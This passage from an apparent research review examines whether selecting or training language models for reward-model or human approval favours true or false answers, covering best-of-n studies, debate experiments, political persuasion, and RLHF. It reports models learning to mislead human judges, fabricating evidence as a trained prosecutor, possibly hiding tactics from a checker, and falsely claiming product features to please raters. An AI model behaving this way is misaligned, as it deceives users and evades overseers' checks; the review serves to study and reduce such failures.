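Accuracy over all problems is still rising slowly at 8,192 draws under all four. In the subset, accuracy barely changes up to a few hundred draws and then drops, to about 5% in three of the four cases. Harm was especially common under RAMO, the reward model with the lowest crossover in the earlier table. For some combinations of problem set and answering model, even the average accuracy over all problems peaked and then declined.

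The subset figures need some care because a sample of 8,192 from a pool of 10,000 will more often than not include the pool's top-scoring answer, so the result for each problem depends largely on whether that answer is true. The researchers also chose the subset because its accuracy fell, so some of the fall comes from the selection. Still, the table shows that average accuracy can rise even when nearly every winner on some problems is eventually false.

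### Larger variance is not the same as a dominant tail

More sampling still helps on average, even though false answers have the larger variance on about 80% of problems. One reason is that the crossover can be at a larger sample size than anyone drew. Under the Skywork model with 8 billion parameters, for example, the MATH figures put it in the tens of thousands.

The summary figures may also be misleading because each covers a whole problem set. If some problems get higher scores than others, that difference adds to the variance, even though best-of-n only compares answers to the same problem.

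On GSM8K, the scores of false answers extend further below the mean than above it under all six reward models. Much of their variance comes from terrible answers with very low scores, which are never selected. The scores of true answers are skewed the same way under five of the six models. When both groups have few very high scores, standard deviations overstate how far each group extends at the top, and false answers catch up later than the formula suggests.

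Yano and colleagues also tested which standard distributions fit the scores, using the Pythia answers to MATH problems. For false answers, a normal curve passed the test on 9% to 45% of problems, depending on which of the four Skywork models scored them. Student's t distribution, which allows heavier tails, passed on 9% to 48%, and a normal curve with added skew passed on 41% to 67%. So the scores are lopsided more than they are heavy-tailed, which agrees with the light tails that Kwa and colleagues found in two older reward models. However, such fits mostly reflect the bulk of the scores and are weak evidence about the top one in ten thousand.

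### Sixty-five combinations and one bad task

Gui and colleagues examined the highest-scoring answers directly, using public data with 32 answers to each of about 500 prompts on five tasks: competition mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge, Python programming and following instructions. The answers came from four 2024 language models. With 13 reward models, this gave 65 combinations of task and reward model. For each combination, they compared the accuracy of the four highest-scoring answers with that of all 32.

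In 59 combinations, the top four answers were at least as accurate as the rest of the pool. In the other six, all on the programming task MBPP+, false answers were over-represented at the top. The table gives the share of pairs in which the true answer scored higher (the win rate), followed by accuracy figures in percentage points.

| Reward model on MBPP+ | Win rate of true answers | Top four minus all 32 | Best $n$ | Loss from best $n$ to $n=32$ |
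|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 54% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 51% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 48% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling-7B-alpha | 39% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |

Only with Eurus-RM-7B does accuracy clearly rise and then fall by the researchers' statistical standard. It is highest with two draws and 5.9 points lower with 32. Any selection using Starling-7B-alpha, InternLM2-7B or Nemotron gave lower accuracy than choosing an answer at random. Accuracy was also lower with the small InternLM2 model and the Skywork model, but the evidence for those losses is weaker.

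The win rates explain the two patterns. The best $n$ is 2 in both rows where true answers win more than half of their contests, and 1 in the four rows where they don't. So only Eurus and Skywork show the effect this report is about, where true answers have a small advantage in pairs that disappears among the highest scores.

The problem occurred even in Starling-7B-alpha, one of the two models in which Kwa and colleagues found no sign of heavy tails, and in Nemotron, which has 340 billion parameters.

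The top-scoring wrong programs were about 13% longer than other wrong programs. They were also more likely to be valid Python, to define the function the prompt asked for and to include a description of it, but less likely to contain worked examples or checks. It looks as if polish raised their scores, but Gui and colleagues don't show that any of these features did.

The accuracy of the top-scored answers also depended heavily on which model wrote them. The top four programs under Eurus were 13 points more accurate than the pool when Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote the programs, but 12.7 points less accurate when Claude 3 Haiku did. With Haiku's programs, accuracy fell 17.8 points from its peak. In the other five bad combinations, the difference from the pool also changed sign from one answering model to another. Whether a reward model has a good or bad tail on a task therefore depends on the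 kind of mistakes the answering model makes.

### A failure that was partly a formatting error

Gui and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment on mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each of 500 MATH problems and 1,319 GSM8K problems, and four newer reward models scored every answer. When the question and answer were presented normally, the accuracy of the top-scored answer showed no statistically clear fall for any reward model on either set, even when it was chosen from all 256 answers.

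The reward models then scored the answers without the questions. With one of the four models, Tulu-3 8B, accuracy on MATH peaked at four draws and was 6 points lower at 256. Accuracy among the top-scoring 1% of answers was 3 points below the overall average, compared with 5 points above it when the question was included. True answers still scored higher than false ones in 58% of pairs. Both this win rate and the early peak match the earlier normal-distribution example in which false answers had more varied scores.

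Two controls cast doubt on the idea that the reward model failed because it wasn't given the question. In one, the researchers kept the usual chat format but replaced each question with a note that it had been omitted. The clear fall in accuracy disappeared, and the top 1% of answers were again about 5 points more accurate than average. In the other, they paired each answer with the wrong question. This reduced the win rate to 61%, but accuracy fell only 1 point after its peak, which could be chance.

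In the answer-only condition, the researchers removed the question and put the answer in the user's turn instead, so the reward model was scoring an unusual kind of text. The top-scoring answers in this condition were shorter, had fewer equations and were less likely to state a final answer in the expected form. The result is good evidence that a score can favour true answers in pairwise comparisons but false ones among the top-scoring answers. It is weak evidence about ordinary use, because developers don't normally present answers this way.

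The full set of mathematics results, including controls, suggests that accuracy peaks after fewer draws when true answers are only slightly favored. There were 20 combinations of problem set, reward model and input format. In the six where true answers won fewer than 65% of pairs, accuracy peaked between 4 and 16 draws. In the other fourteen, it peaked between 12 and 256. This evidence is only suggestive, because most of the drops after the peak were too small to distinguish from chance, and the first six combinations all involved missing or mismatched questions.

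### A clear fall on school mathematics

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, found a larger effect on ordinary inputs. They drew up to 512 answers per problem from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model, and selected among them mainly with OASST, a reward model from 2023. On GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at 512 draws. It fell from 11.5% to 8.5% on MATH and from 17.3% to 1.7% on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks.

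Guessing should score well above the last figure, 1.7%, because many BIG-Bench Hard questions offer a short list of options. The selected responses probably often failed to give an answer in a form the marking program could read. That would still be a failure of selection, but a different one from choosing a persuasive false answer.

OASST's age alone doesn't explain the fall in accuracy, since Yu and colleagues plotted the same rise and fall on GSM8K for two small Skywork models from 2025. They preferred OASST because it performed better than either. Gui and colleagues also tested one of the two, with about 1 billion parameters, on the same problem set. Its accuracy peaked at 12 draws and fell by only 0.7 points by 256, which could be chance. Their experiment used answers from a larger model, so the reward model was ranking a different mix of mistakes.

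### Why the studies disagree

Taken at face value, these results range from failure in six of 65 combinations to a false-answer variance that should cause failure on four problems in five. Much of the gap comes from how far up the ranking each study could measure. With 32 answers per prompt, the top four are the top eighth, and a defect confined to the top one in a thousand would hardly show. The performance of Cobbe and colleagues' verifier began to fall after 400 draws, and in Yano and colleagues' subset three of the four reward models were still slightly better at 256 draws than at 32. A pool of 32 would have shown no problem in any of these cases, and it can't show what happens at $n=1{,}000$.

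The studies also count different things, so both numbers can be right. Yano and colleagues' 71% is the share of cases in which the means and variances are ordered in a way that would cause trouble if scores were normally distributed. Gui and colleagues' six is the number of combinations in which false answers were in fact over-represented near the top, on average over about 500 prompts. Averaging can hide failures on individual prompts, because 400 prompts where true answers are over-represented near the top easily outweigh 100 where false ones are.

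The effects of task and model age are harder to separate. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on programming, all from 2024 or earlier, and tested the newer Skywork models only on mathematics. The older models had no bad tops on mathematics either, at least among 32 answers, which suggests that programming is the harder task for a reward model. This is plausible because a program can look finished but fail on a single unusual input, and a reader who doesn't run it may never notice. Yano and colleagues tested newer reward models on competitive programming, but the averages in their accuracy table combine programming with mathematics.

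True answers also had a comfortable lead in most of these tests. If the scores were normally distributed, the MATH figures from Yano and colleagues would imply that a true answer outscores a wrong one in 67% to 80% of pairs. Rates as low as 55% are rare in this evidence. Gui and colleagues' tables show such rates on ordinary inputs for two reward models, Eurus and Skywork, on MBPP+, and in both cases accuracy peaked at two draws. But the tables include these cases because accuracy was poor at the top scores, so we can't use them to estimate how often a small lead goes with that problem.

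These results all come from tasks with an answer key or a set of tests, scored by public reward models. Questions about history, medicine or policy may have no answer key, and false answers to them can be persuasive in ways that a wrong sum can't. People also didn't rank any of the answers. Reward models learn from human judgments but add errors of their own, so some of the false winners here might not have fooled a person, and others might have fooled people more easily. Repeating even Gui and colleagues' test on one task with human raters would take about 16,000 ratings, and looking as far up the ranking as Yano and colleagues did would take 10,000 for every problem.

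## Does selecting for persuasiveness help the true side or the false side?

Persuasion experiments can put people in the place of the reward model. The one closest to our question is in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). A judge who couldn't read a science-fiction story saw a question about it and two possible answers, one correct and one a plausible mistake. Language models that had read the story then tried to persuade the judge.

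In a debate, two copies of a model argued for opposite answers over three rounds. In the single-adviser version, one model argued for one answer and the judge could question it. The adviser defended the wrong answer as often as the right one, and the judge didn't know which one it was defending. The models could quote the story, and a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text. The judge was told to trust only verified quotations.

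To make the arguments more persuasive, the researchers applied best-of-n in each round. GPT-4-Turbo, which hadn't seen the story either, played the judge. It scored each argument by estimating how likely it was to pick the model's assigned answer after reading that argument. This step didn't use the correct answer.

In earlier sections, true and false answers competed in one pool. In a debate, selection happens within each side, so the result is close to the earlier contest between two maxima, where the best of $n$ true arguments faces the best of $n$ false ones.

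The table shows how often judges picked the correct answer when GPT-4-Turbo argued with $n=16$.

| What the judge had | Human judges | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 60% | 48% |
| A single adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Two opposed debaters | 88% | 76% |

In the main test, 21 people made 953 judgements on 47 questions. The model judge, also GPT-4-Turbo, was right 92.5% of the time when it could read the story itself.

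### Stronger selection with and without an opponent

Khan and colleagues tested the effect of stronger selection by running a tournament between 20 debaters built from four language models. The debaters sampled up to 32 candidates for each argument, and some also revised their arguments after criticism. Each debater received separate Elo ratings for arguing the correct and incorrect sides. The difference between two Elo ratings is proportional to the log-odds of winning.

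Debaters did better when arguing for the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters that were more persuasive overall. When copies of the same debater faced each other on 400 new questions, the more persuasive debaters also produced more accurate verdicts. Debaters differed in persuasiveness mostly because they used different language models, but the pattern also held within the best-of-n versions of GPT-4-Turbo and within those of Claude 2.1. For GPT-4-Turbo, persuasiveness levelled off after 16 draws.

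With a single adviser, the result reversed. As $n$ grew, advisers defending the wrong answer gained more than advisers defending the right one, and the judge's accuracy fell. By $n=16$, the model judge was only six points more accurate with an adviser than without one.

All these trends come from model judges. The human judges in the main test were tested only at $n=16$, so their results show that debate beats a single adviser but not how either changes with $n$. In a smaller test, people judged debates between weaker models. They were less accurate than with GPT-4-Turbo, and the gap between their accuracy with right and wrong advisers was smaller. This agrees with the tournament, but the researchers changed the language model and the questions as well as the amount of selection.

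The range of $n$ is also narrow. Earlier sections described scores that favoured true answers for dozens or hundreds of draws before favouring false ones, so results from up to 32 draws can't rule out a later reversal here.

### Why might an opponent reverse the direction?

Part of the single-adviser result may be arithmetic. Accuracy is 50% plus half the gap between how often the judge accepts right advice and how often the judge accepts wrong advice, so an accuracy of 54% means a gap of only 8 points.

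Suppose a judge accepts right advice 88% of the time and wrong advice 73% of the time, which are log-odds of 2 and 1. The judge's accuracy is 57%. If selection adds 1 to both log-odds, the rates become 95% and 88%, and accuracy drops to 54% because the acceptance rate for right advice had less room to rise. In a debate, equal gains cancel, so a true side that leads by 1 in log-odds still wins 73% of the time.

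A fall in accuracy with a single adviser doesn't prove that the best false arguments improved more than the best true ones. Equal gains by both sides also can't explain why the true side's lead grew in debates, because log-odds have no ceiling.

Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained on human feedback already argue well for correct answers, so selection helps more when they argue for wrong ones, perhaps by finding deceptive approaches. That may explain the single-adviser result, but if it were the whole explanation, debate should get worse too.

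The reversal may occur because an opponent does the most damage to the best false arguments. A false argument can be very persuasive by quoting the story selectively. A lone adviser leaves out the passages that would refute it, but an opponent has a strong incentive to quote them. Fewer false arguments would then remain highly persuasive. The best true arguments would lose less, because the story contains less evidence against them.

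The judges' mistakes fit this interpretation. In 74% of the single-adviser cases that people got wrong, they had failed to draw out key evidence from an adviser defending the wrong answer. In 67% of the debates they got wrong, the debater on the correct side had chosen its quotations badly. Selection itself doesn't explain the difference, because GPT-4-Turbo scored a debater's candidate arguments beside a stock reply that only asserted the other answer. It didn't see the real opponent's latest argument, which the judge later read in the transcript.

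The opponent may not need to rebut anything, though. Model judges were most accurate after only one or two rounds, and in the first round both sides write without seeing each other's argument. Most of the benefit may come from judges seeing evidence for both answers.

This could be tested directly by drawing a few hundred arguments for each answer and having judges score every argument three times: alone, beside an independent argument for the other answer, and followed by a reply written against it. If the explanation is right, the scores of the most persuasive false arguments should fall more under opposition than those of average false arguments. If the scores of all false arguments fall by about the same amount, the opponent only lowers their mean. Varying $n$ separately for each side would then show whether the change in the tail is large enough to reverse the trend.

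### How much depends on the evidence

In Khan and colleagues' experiment, verified quotations helped the true side and free argument helped the false side. When they removed the quotations and allowed only arguments, the model judge became less accurate, both in debates and with a single adviser. The judge was more accurate with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together.

The researchers expect that without verified quotations, a debater defending the false answer could invent a different story to support it, and a judge who can't read the original could not detect this. They also tried debate on ten standard benchmarks where the debaters knew no more than the judge. Debate lowered accuracy on nine of them compared with answering the question directly. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

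Later experiments mostly confirm that people judge better with debate than with one adviser. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known developments in science and technology, with no text hidden from the judges. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised human accuracy from 41% to 58%, while accuracy with a single adviser barely changed, from 51% to 49%. The 507 participants were split across five experiments, so each comparison involves far fewer people, and 58% is not far above guessing.

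Model judges gave mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that all five types of judge it compared were more accurate with debate than with a single adviser, by as much as 19 points, when the debaters knew something about the judge's background.

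None of these comparisons varied how strongly the arguments were selected. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) varied this in a related procedure with separate roles for supporting and attacking an answer. Raising the number of draws, $n$, from 1 to 2 or 4 barely changed the judge's final accuracy. Sometimes the models' truth-seeking moves and misleading moves both got stronger, and the effects offset each other. The result doesn't reproduce the tournament's trend, but it is only weak evidence against it because four draws is very little selection.

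*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tested much stronger optimisation by training a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash with reinforcement learning, using the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. Without a critic, the model soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and its performance on the task got worse. When a critic argued against each answer, the judge stayed reliable and the gains lasted through many training steps. A weaker judge made the exploitation start sooner, but an extra round of debate could offset this. This is good evidence that an opponent still helps under heavy optimisation, at least when the judge is a model.

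### Persuasion with no opponent

Most people who ask a chatbot for advice hear from one adviser. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied this case in three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, most of whom talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers told the model which position to argue for, and participants rated their agreement with that position before and after. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

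For some conversations, the researchers applied best-of-n to every reply, with 12 candidates in one experiment and 20 in another. Their reward model was a version of GPT-4o that they trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a participant's opinion would move.

With open models, this selection moved opinions by a further 2.3 points on the 100-point scale. With commercial models, the further shift averaged only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their candidate replies were more alike and gave the reward model less to choose from.

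Another version of GPT-4o with web search checked 466,769 factual claims for accuracy. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. Selecting the open models' replies for persuasiveness lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. By contrast, supervised training on successful conversations raised that share by 4.9 points but didn't make the models detectably more persuasive.

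This experiment shows that selecting for persuasiveness can favour replies with more false claims, whichever side they support. It doesn't show whether selection favours the true side of a question, because political positions aren't true or false in the way that answers about a story are.

Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the false claims may be a by-product. Persuasive conversations contained more factual claims of every kind, and models that made many claims tended to be less accurate. The most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training produced 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16.0% of them inaccurate. These combinations therefore produced roughly seven times as many false claims and about three times as many accurate ones.

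Two further results support the by-product explanation. Conditions with more false claims were not more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. One model was also no more persuasive when they told it to use made-up information than when they told it to use facts. But that instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of how a large increase in false claims would affect persuasiveness.

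Readers may give higher approval scores to replies that make more claims, without favoring false ones. Selection then picks the replies with the most claims, and if those are less accurate, false claims become more common. Readers could weaken this effect by checking a few claims, but few people will check 22 claims in one conversation.

Training for persuasion doesn't always make a model more persuasive. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues had 835 Americans read political texts by a small model at different stages of training. Supervised training on persuasive arguments increased attitude change modestly, but further training on pairs of more and less persuasive arguments had no measurable additional effect. This is almost the reverse of the result for open models in the UK experiments, where choosing among replies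 helped and supervised training didn't. The training data and methods differed too much between the studies to say why. Dalmiere's group didn't compare true with false arguments.

### Training a prosecutor

Selecting among 12 or 20 replies can't change a model's behavior much. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to change a model more. The model played the prosecutor, and another language model played a juror, in trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence for each case and three turns to argue for conviction.

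The reward was the change in the juror's stated probability of conviction, plus a small bonus for writing in the right format. It did not depend on whether the prosecutor's claims were true. Because the list of evidence was fixed, the researchers could use another model to check for fabrications, meaning claims about evidence that wasn't on the list. That model also checked for ten other misaligned tactics, such as misrepresenting real evidence, pressing the juror to change their belief and making threats.

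A stubborn juror began with a 10% probability of conviction, which the two main models initially raised by 49 and 37 percentage points. After 100 training steps, both raised it by 86 points, out of a possible 90. The average number of different misaligned tactics per trial rose by more than a quarter, and fabrications rose from about one per trial to more than six. The trained models also fabricated more in two tasks they hadn't trained on, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

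Wei and colleagues then examined which tactics were associated with larger changes in belief, after adjusting for the strength of each case and the model and prompt used. False information, misrepresentation and pressure on the juror had some of the strongest associations, but logical argument and other legitimate tactics also did well, and the training reward did not favor honest tactics over dishonest ones.

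This seems to conflict with the UK result that false claims weren't more persuasive in themselves. The Old Bailey figures are correlations from a model juror, so they don't show that inventing evidence would sway people in the same way. A model trained against another model can also learn whatever works on that particular judge.

Some of the fabrications weren't deliberate deception. When the researchers asked a trained model whether one of its invented claims was true, the answer was sometimes yes. Given the same claims, later versions made this mistake more often than earlier ones, and all versions made it more often when still in the prosecutor role.

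The researchers tried several ways to reduce misaligned tactics. Telling the model which tactics were acceptable and giving it supervised training on clean examples both helped at first, but the improvement faded during reinforcement learning. After being trained to recognise fabrications, the model detected them almost perfectly, but the number of misaligned tactics it used barely changed.

Subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each misaligned tactic worked better. After 200 steps, it cut these tactics by more than half in both models. The models still became about 26% more persuasive, compared with 76% and 132% under unrestricted training. The best compromise combined the penalty with the list of acceptable tactics and clean examples from a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini. This cut misaligned tactics by 72% in the smaller model and 61% in the larger one, while persuasiveness rose by 31% and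 49%.

Pressure and threats fell more than false or misleading statements did. The figures may also be too favourable, because the same model checked for misaligned tactics during training and measured the final results. A prosecutor could learn to hide a tactic from that checker and appear to have given it up.

### How small is the truth edge among people?

People overestimate how believable the truth is. In *Why Don't People Lie More?*, Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025) asked 100 students to record two short videos each, one about a real news event and one about an event they had made up. The students could earn money by convincing viewers that either video was true. Another 193 people then watched 20 videos each and earned money for telling the true ones from the false ones.

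| | True videos believed | False videos believed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students' forecasts | 67% | 51% | 16 points |
| Viewers' actual judgements | 56% | 52% | 4 points |

The students' forecasts were almost right for their lies but much too high for their true stories, so the true stories' actual advantage over the lies was only a quarter of what the students expected.

Suppose a viewer believes a video whenever it seems credible enough, and credibility is normally distributed with about the same spread for true and false videos. The two rates then imply that true videos are only 0.1 standard deviations more credible on average, compared with the 0.3 assumed in most examples in earlier sections. At 0.1, a true video would seem more credible than a false one in about 53% of pairs.

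When the edge is this small, a slightly wider spread among false videos can cancel it within a few draws. If the spread is 1 among true videos and 1.05 among false ones, the crossover formula predicts that the best false video will match the best true one at about 7 draws, compared with 66 million for an edge of 0.3. The formula is rough, but its error is far smaller than the difference between these two results.

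Arguments from language models may give a different advantage, and it isn't clear whether it favours the true side or the false side. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had 123 students discuss reasoning questions with GPT-4.5, which argued for an assigned answer. On the last question, chosen from those the student was least sure about, the model always disagreed with the student's first answer. It persuaded the student 76% of the time when it was right and 82% when it was wrong.

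That difference could easily be due to chance. The margin of error runs from a lead of about 1.2 log-odds for false answers to a lead of 0.6 for true ones. The first conversation was about a question the student felt sure of. In it, the model succeeded 81% of the time when right and 61% when wrong, but this gap could also be due to chance. Across four experiments, Jones and colleagues found an advantage for truth only among people who were already very confident in their own answer. Most people ask for advice about things they are unsure of, where that advantage may be close to zero.

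True answers can also have a large edge. Human judges were 88% accurate in the story debates, where they saw verified quotations and heard from an opposing debater. The edge seems to depend heavily on what evidence people can see, so no single figure will apply to all questions.

The edge may also come partly from the models. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models persuaded better when they argued for what they already believed. This helps the true side if a model's beliefs are mostly correct, but it would help the false side on questions where the model is mistaken.

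### Has anyone measured the spread?

Khan and colleagues come closest. For each set of 16 candidate arguments, they compared the highest and lowest estimated chances that the judge would choose the debater's answer. The estimates varied much more among arguments for the incorrect answer. According to the earlier theory, this should help the false side as $n$ grows, but in debates the true side's lead widened.

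Measuring the spread in probabilities may explain the conflict. Arguments for the correct answer are more likely to have probabilities near 100%, where there is little room to vary. In one example from the paper, two arguments by the same debater had estimated chances of 99.98% and 95.4%. They differ by less than 5 percentage points but by 5.8 in log-odds, which is more than the difference between 10% and 95%. In log-odds, arguments for the correct answer might vary as much as arguments for the wrong one, or more. The estimates also came from a model that was given only a stock reply from the other side, so they don't show how much spread remains after a real opponent has argued back.

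For people, the best available evidence comes from the news videos. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia plot how often viewers believed each video, separately for true and false ones, so their data could be used to measure how much belief varies within each group. But only about 19 people saw each video, so chance alone would make the share who believed it vary by about 11 percentage points, nearly three times the gap between the true and false averages.

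A hundred videos of each kind are also too few to compare the spreads reliably. Even with perfect measurements and normally distributed scores, a 20% larger spread among false videos would be less than two standard errors from no difference. A 5% difference is enough to matter when the edge is 0.1, and detecting it reliably would take at least 1,700 arguments of each kind, each judged by many people.

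## Does training on human approval make answers truer or only better liked?

To see how training affects truth, researchers need to measure both approval and correctness in the same model, before and after training. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did this with human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. After training, people approved of more answers, but the answers were no more likely to be correct. Other researchers later found serious problems in the experiment, and those problems help show when true answers have any advantage.

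### More approval but no more correct answers

The experiment had two tasks. In the reading task, the model had to choose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argue for its choice. In the programming task, it had to write a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test for that problem. Each problem had 34 tests on average.

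Wen and colleagues used substitutes for human ratings during training because having people rate every answer would have cost too much. For the reading task, they tried two reward models. The task-specific one was trained on the human verdicts that Khan and colleagues collected in their persuasion experiments. The general one was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers to their own prompts.

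For programming, the reward was whether a program passed the two easiest tests. A pilot study had shown that human evaluators wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. This reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, nearly as strongly as one human's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63) and more strongly than true correctness correlated with human verdicts (0.49).

The researchers then had people spend a total of 150 hours judging the results. Thirty-five readers had three minutes per question and could see the passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. None of the judges knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training, and they earned more money for correct verdicts.

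| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Human verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that people approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last row uses only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in difficulty can't explain the rise.

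About half the reading answers were correct, so we can estimate the truth edge from the second row. Before training on the task-specific reward, judges approved correct answers about 14 percentage points more often than wrong ones. After training, they approved wrong answers about 17 points more often, which made their judgments less accurate than chance. With the general reward, the truth edge shrank from about 18 points to about 4.

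Any selection for approval tends to make both right and wrong answers better liked, so it isn't alarming in itself that wrong answers became more convincing. The problem is that wrong answers gained more approval than right ones, while right answers became no more common.

One possible reason, based on the judges' comments, is that they had relied on signs of carelessness to recognize wrong answers, and training removed those signs. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often easy to spot. Some, for example, began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent, and their invented or selectively quoted evidence was more convincing.

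Something similar happened in programming. In one case, the trained model wrote an incorrect program that passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set of tests. The original model's program passed 58% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether their answers were correct, and again had people judge answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading task, the model had learned to choose the right answer without learning to explain it, and judges often said they were unsure.

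### The missing story

Researchers who wanted to build on this work found a basic problem with the reading experiment. The reward models were given the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but not the story, so they could not check the argument against it.

The model in training also had little information, because the code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens. The re-examiners used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough to answer the question, and it classified 86–88% of them as insufficient. When they reran the original code, the trained model chose the same option, either A or B, about 98% of the time, so it would be right about half the time regardless of the story.

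When the experiment was rerun with the original code, the reward model's scores again rose while accuracy fell slightly. The researchers who did the rerun then gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and revised the prompts so that the model reasoned before answering. This time, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

The re-examiners also tried the newer model and revised prompts with the stories cut again and hidden from the reward model. Accuracy stayed near chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The full story seems to account for most of the gain in accuracy, but the earlier decline disappeared even without it. They didn't test whether the newer model or the revised prompts ended the decline.

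Programming had a milder form of the same problem. The code cut off about 35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that people find hard to read. The re-examiners said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

In a published reply, the original team defended the flawed rewards as part of the design. They wanted to study what happens when supervision is poor, and a person with little time can't check a long article either. They also pointed out that popular training software often shortens inputs. They still considered the deception unintended because they had never prompted the model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so.

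This is a fair defence of the claim that nobody asked for deception, but a weaker one of the paper's claim to have studied a standard training pipeline, because the paper didn't mention that the reward models never saw the story. Khan and colleagues had also kept the story from their judges, but gave them verified quotations and often an opposing debater.

The rerun left out the human study, the retraining of the programming model and the task-specific reward. Its new prompt also told the reward model to assess whether the answer was correct, so the repaired reward was closer to a correctness check than to ordinary approval. The repaired training made answers truer, but we don't know whether people would have found the remaining wrong answers more convincing.

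The original human results are still good evidence that training a model to win approval from a judge who can't check the facts makes its wrong answers more convincing, even to people who have a few minutes to check, but they are poor evidence of how large the effect is in ordinary training.

### What the judge can see

Neither side put it this way, but the dispute can be read as a case where true answers lose their scoring advantage because the judge can't see the evidence. A judge who hasn't read the story can score an argument for the wrong answer as highly as an argument for the right one. The scores of true and false answers then have almost the same distribution, so a high score is only weak evidence that an answer is true, and selection makes answers more plausible without making them more accurate. If a reward model has the story, it can give lower scores to arguments that conflict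 with it, and true answers regain an advantage that training can amplify.

True answers may keep a slight edge even when judges can't read the story. Khan and colleagues' human judges beat chance when they saw only the question and the two answers, perhaps because some wrong answers were implausible on their own.

Another difficulty for this reading is that the rerun restored the full story to both the reward model and the model in training, so either change might explain the gain. But when Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness, their model improved, presumably with the same shortened stories. That suggests the reward was at least part of what had been limiting the model.

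Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *RLHS* by changing only what the rater knew. A chatbot advised a simulated shopper who wanted a product with a certain feature. The chatbot could see the features of three products, but the shopper could not. Llama-3.1-70B played the shopper and compared pairs of conversations to supply the training feedback.

The researchers scored the outcome at 0 if the shopper bought nothing and −1 if the product lacked the required feature. Otherwise, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the shopper paid. When the rater gave feedback right after the conversation, satisfaction rose throughout training, but the average outcome fell below 0, so shoppers would have done better on average by buying nothing.

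In the other version, the rater gave feedback only after learning whether the product met the requirement. With this delayed feedback, satisfaction and outcomes rose together. Chatbots trained with immediate feedback claimed that products had features they lacked, while those trained with delayed feedback said that no product was suitable. In a separate online study, people also got better outcomes from the chatbots trained with delayed feedback and were more satisfied with them.

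The same group measured the false claims in a follow-up, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). They recorded how often a version of Llama-3-8b said that the cheapest product had the feature the shopper wanted, before and after training for immediate satisfaction.

| What the chatbot's information said | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed the feature after training |
|---|---|---|
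| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

At these rates, if half the products had the feature and the chatbot always had that information, 88% of its claims that the feature was present would be true before training and 59% after. The researchers also estimated the model's internal probability that the feature was present. Training changed those probabilities much less than it changed the claims, so a loss of knowledge wasn't the main reason the claims became less accurate.

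Differences in average approval are enough to explain this, without an unusual tail. When the product lacks the feature, the false answer pleases the shopper more than the true one, and an uninformed rater can't tell which is true. The false answer therefore probably has the higher average approval. When the product has the feature, the true answer is also the pleasing one. A rater could therefore prefer true answers on average across both cases and still reward false ones whenever the truth is unwelcome.

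### Watching approval and accuracy during training

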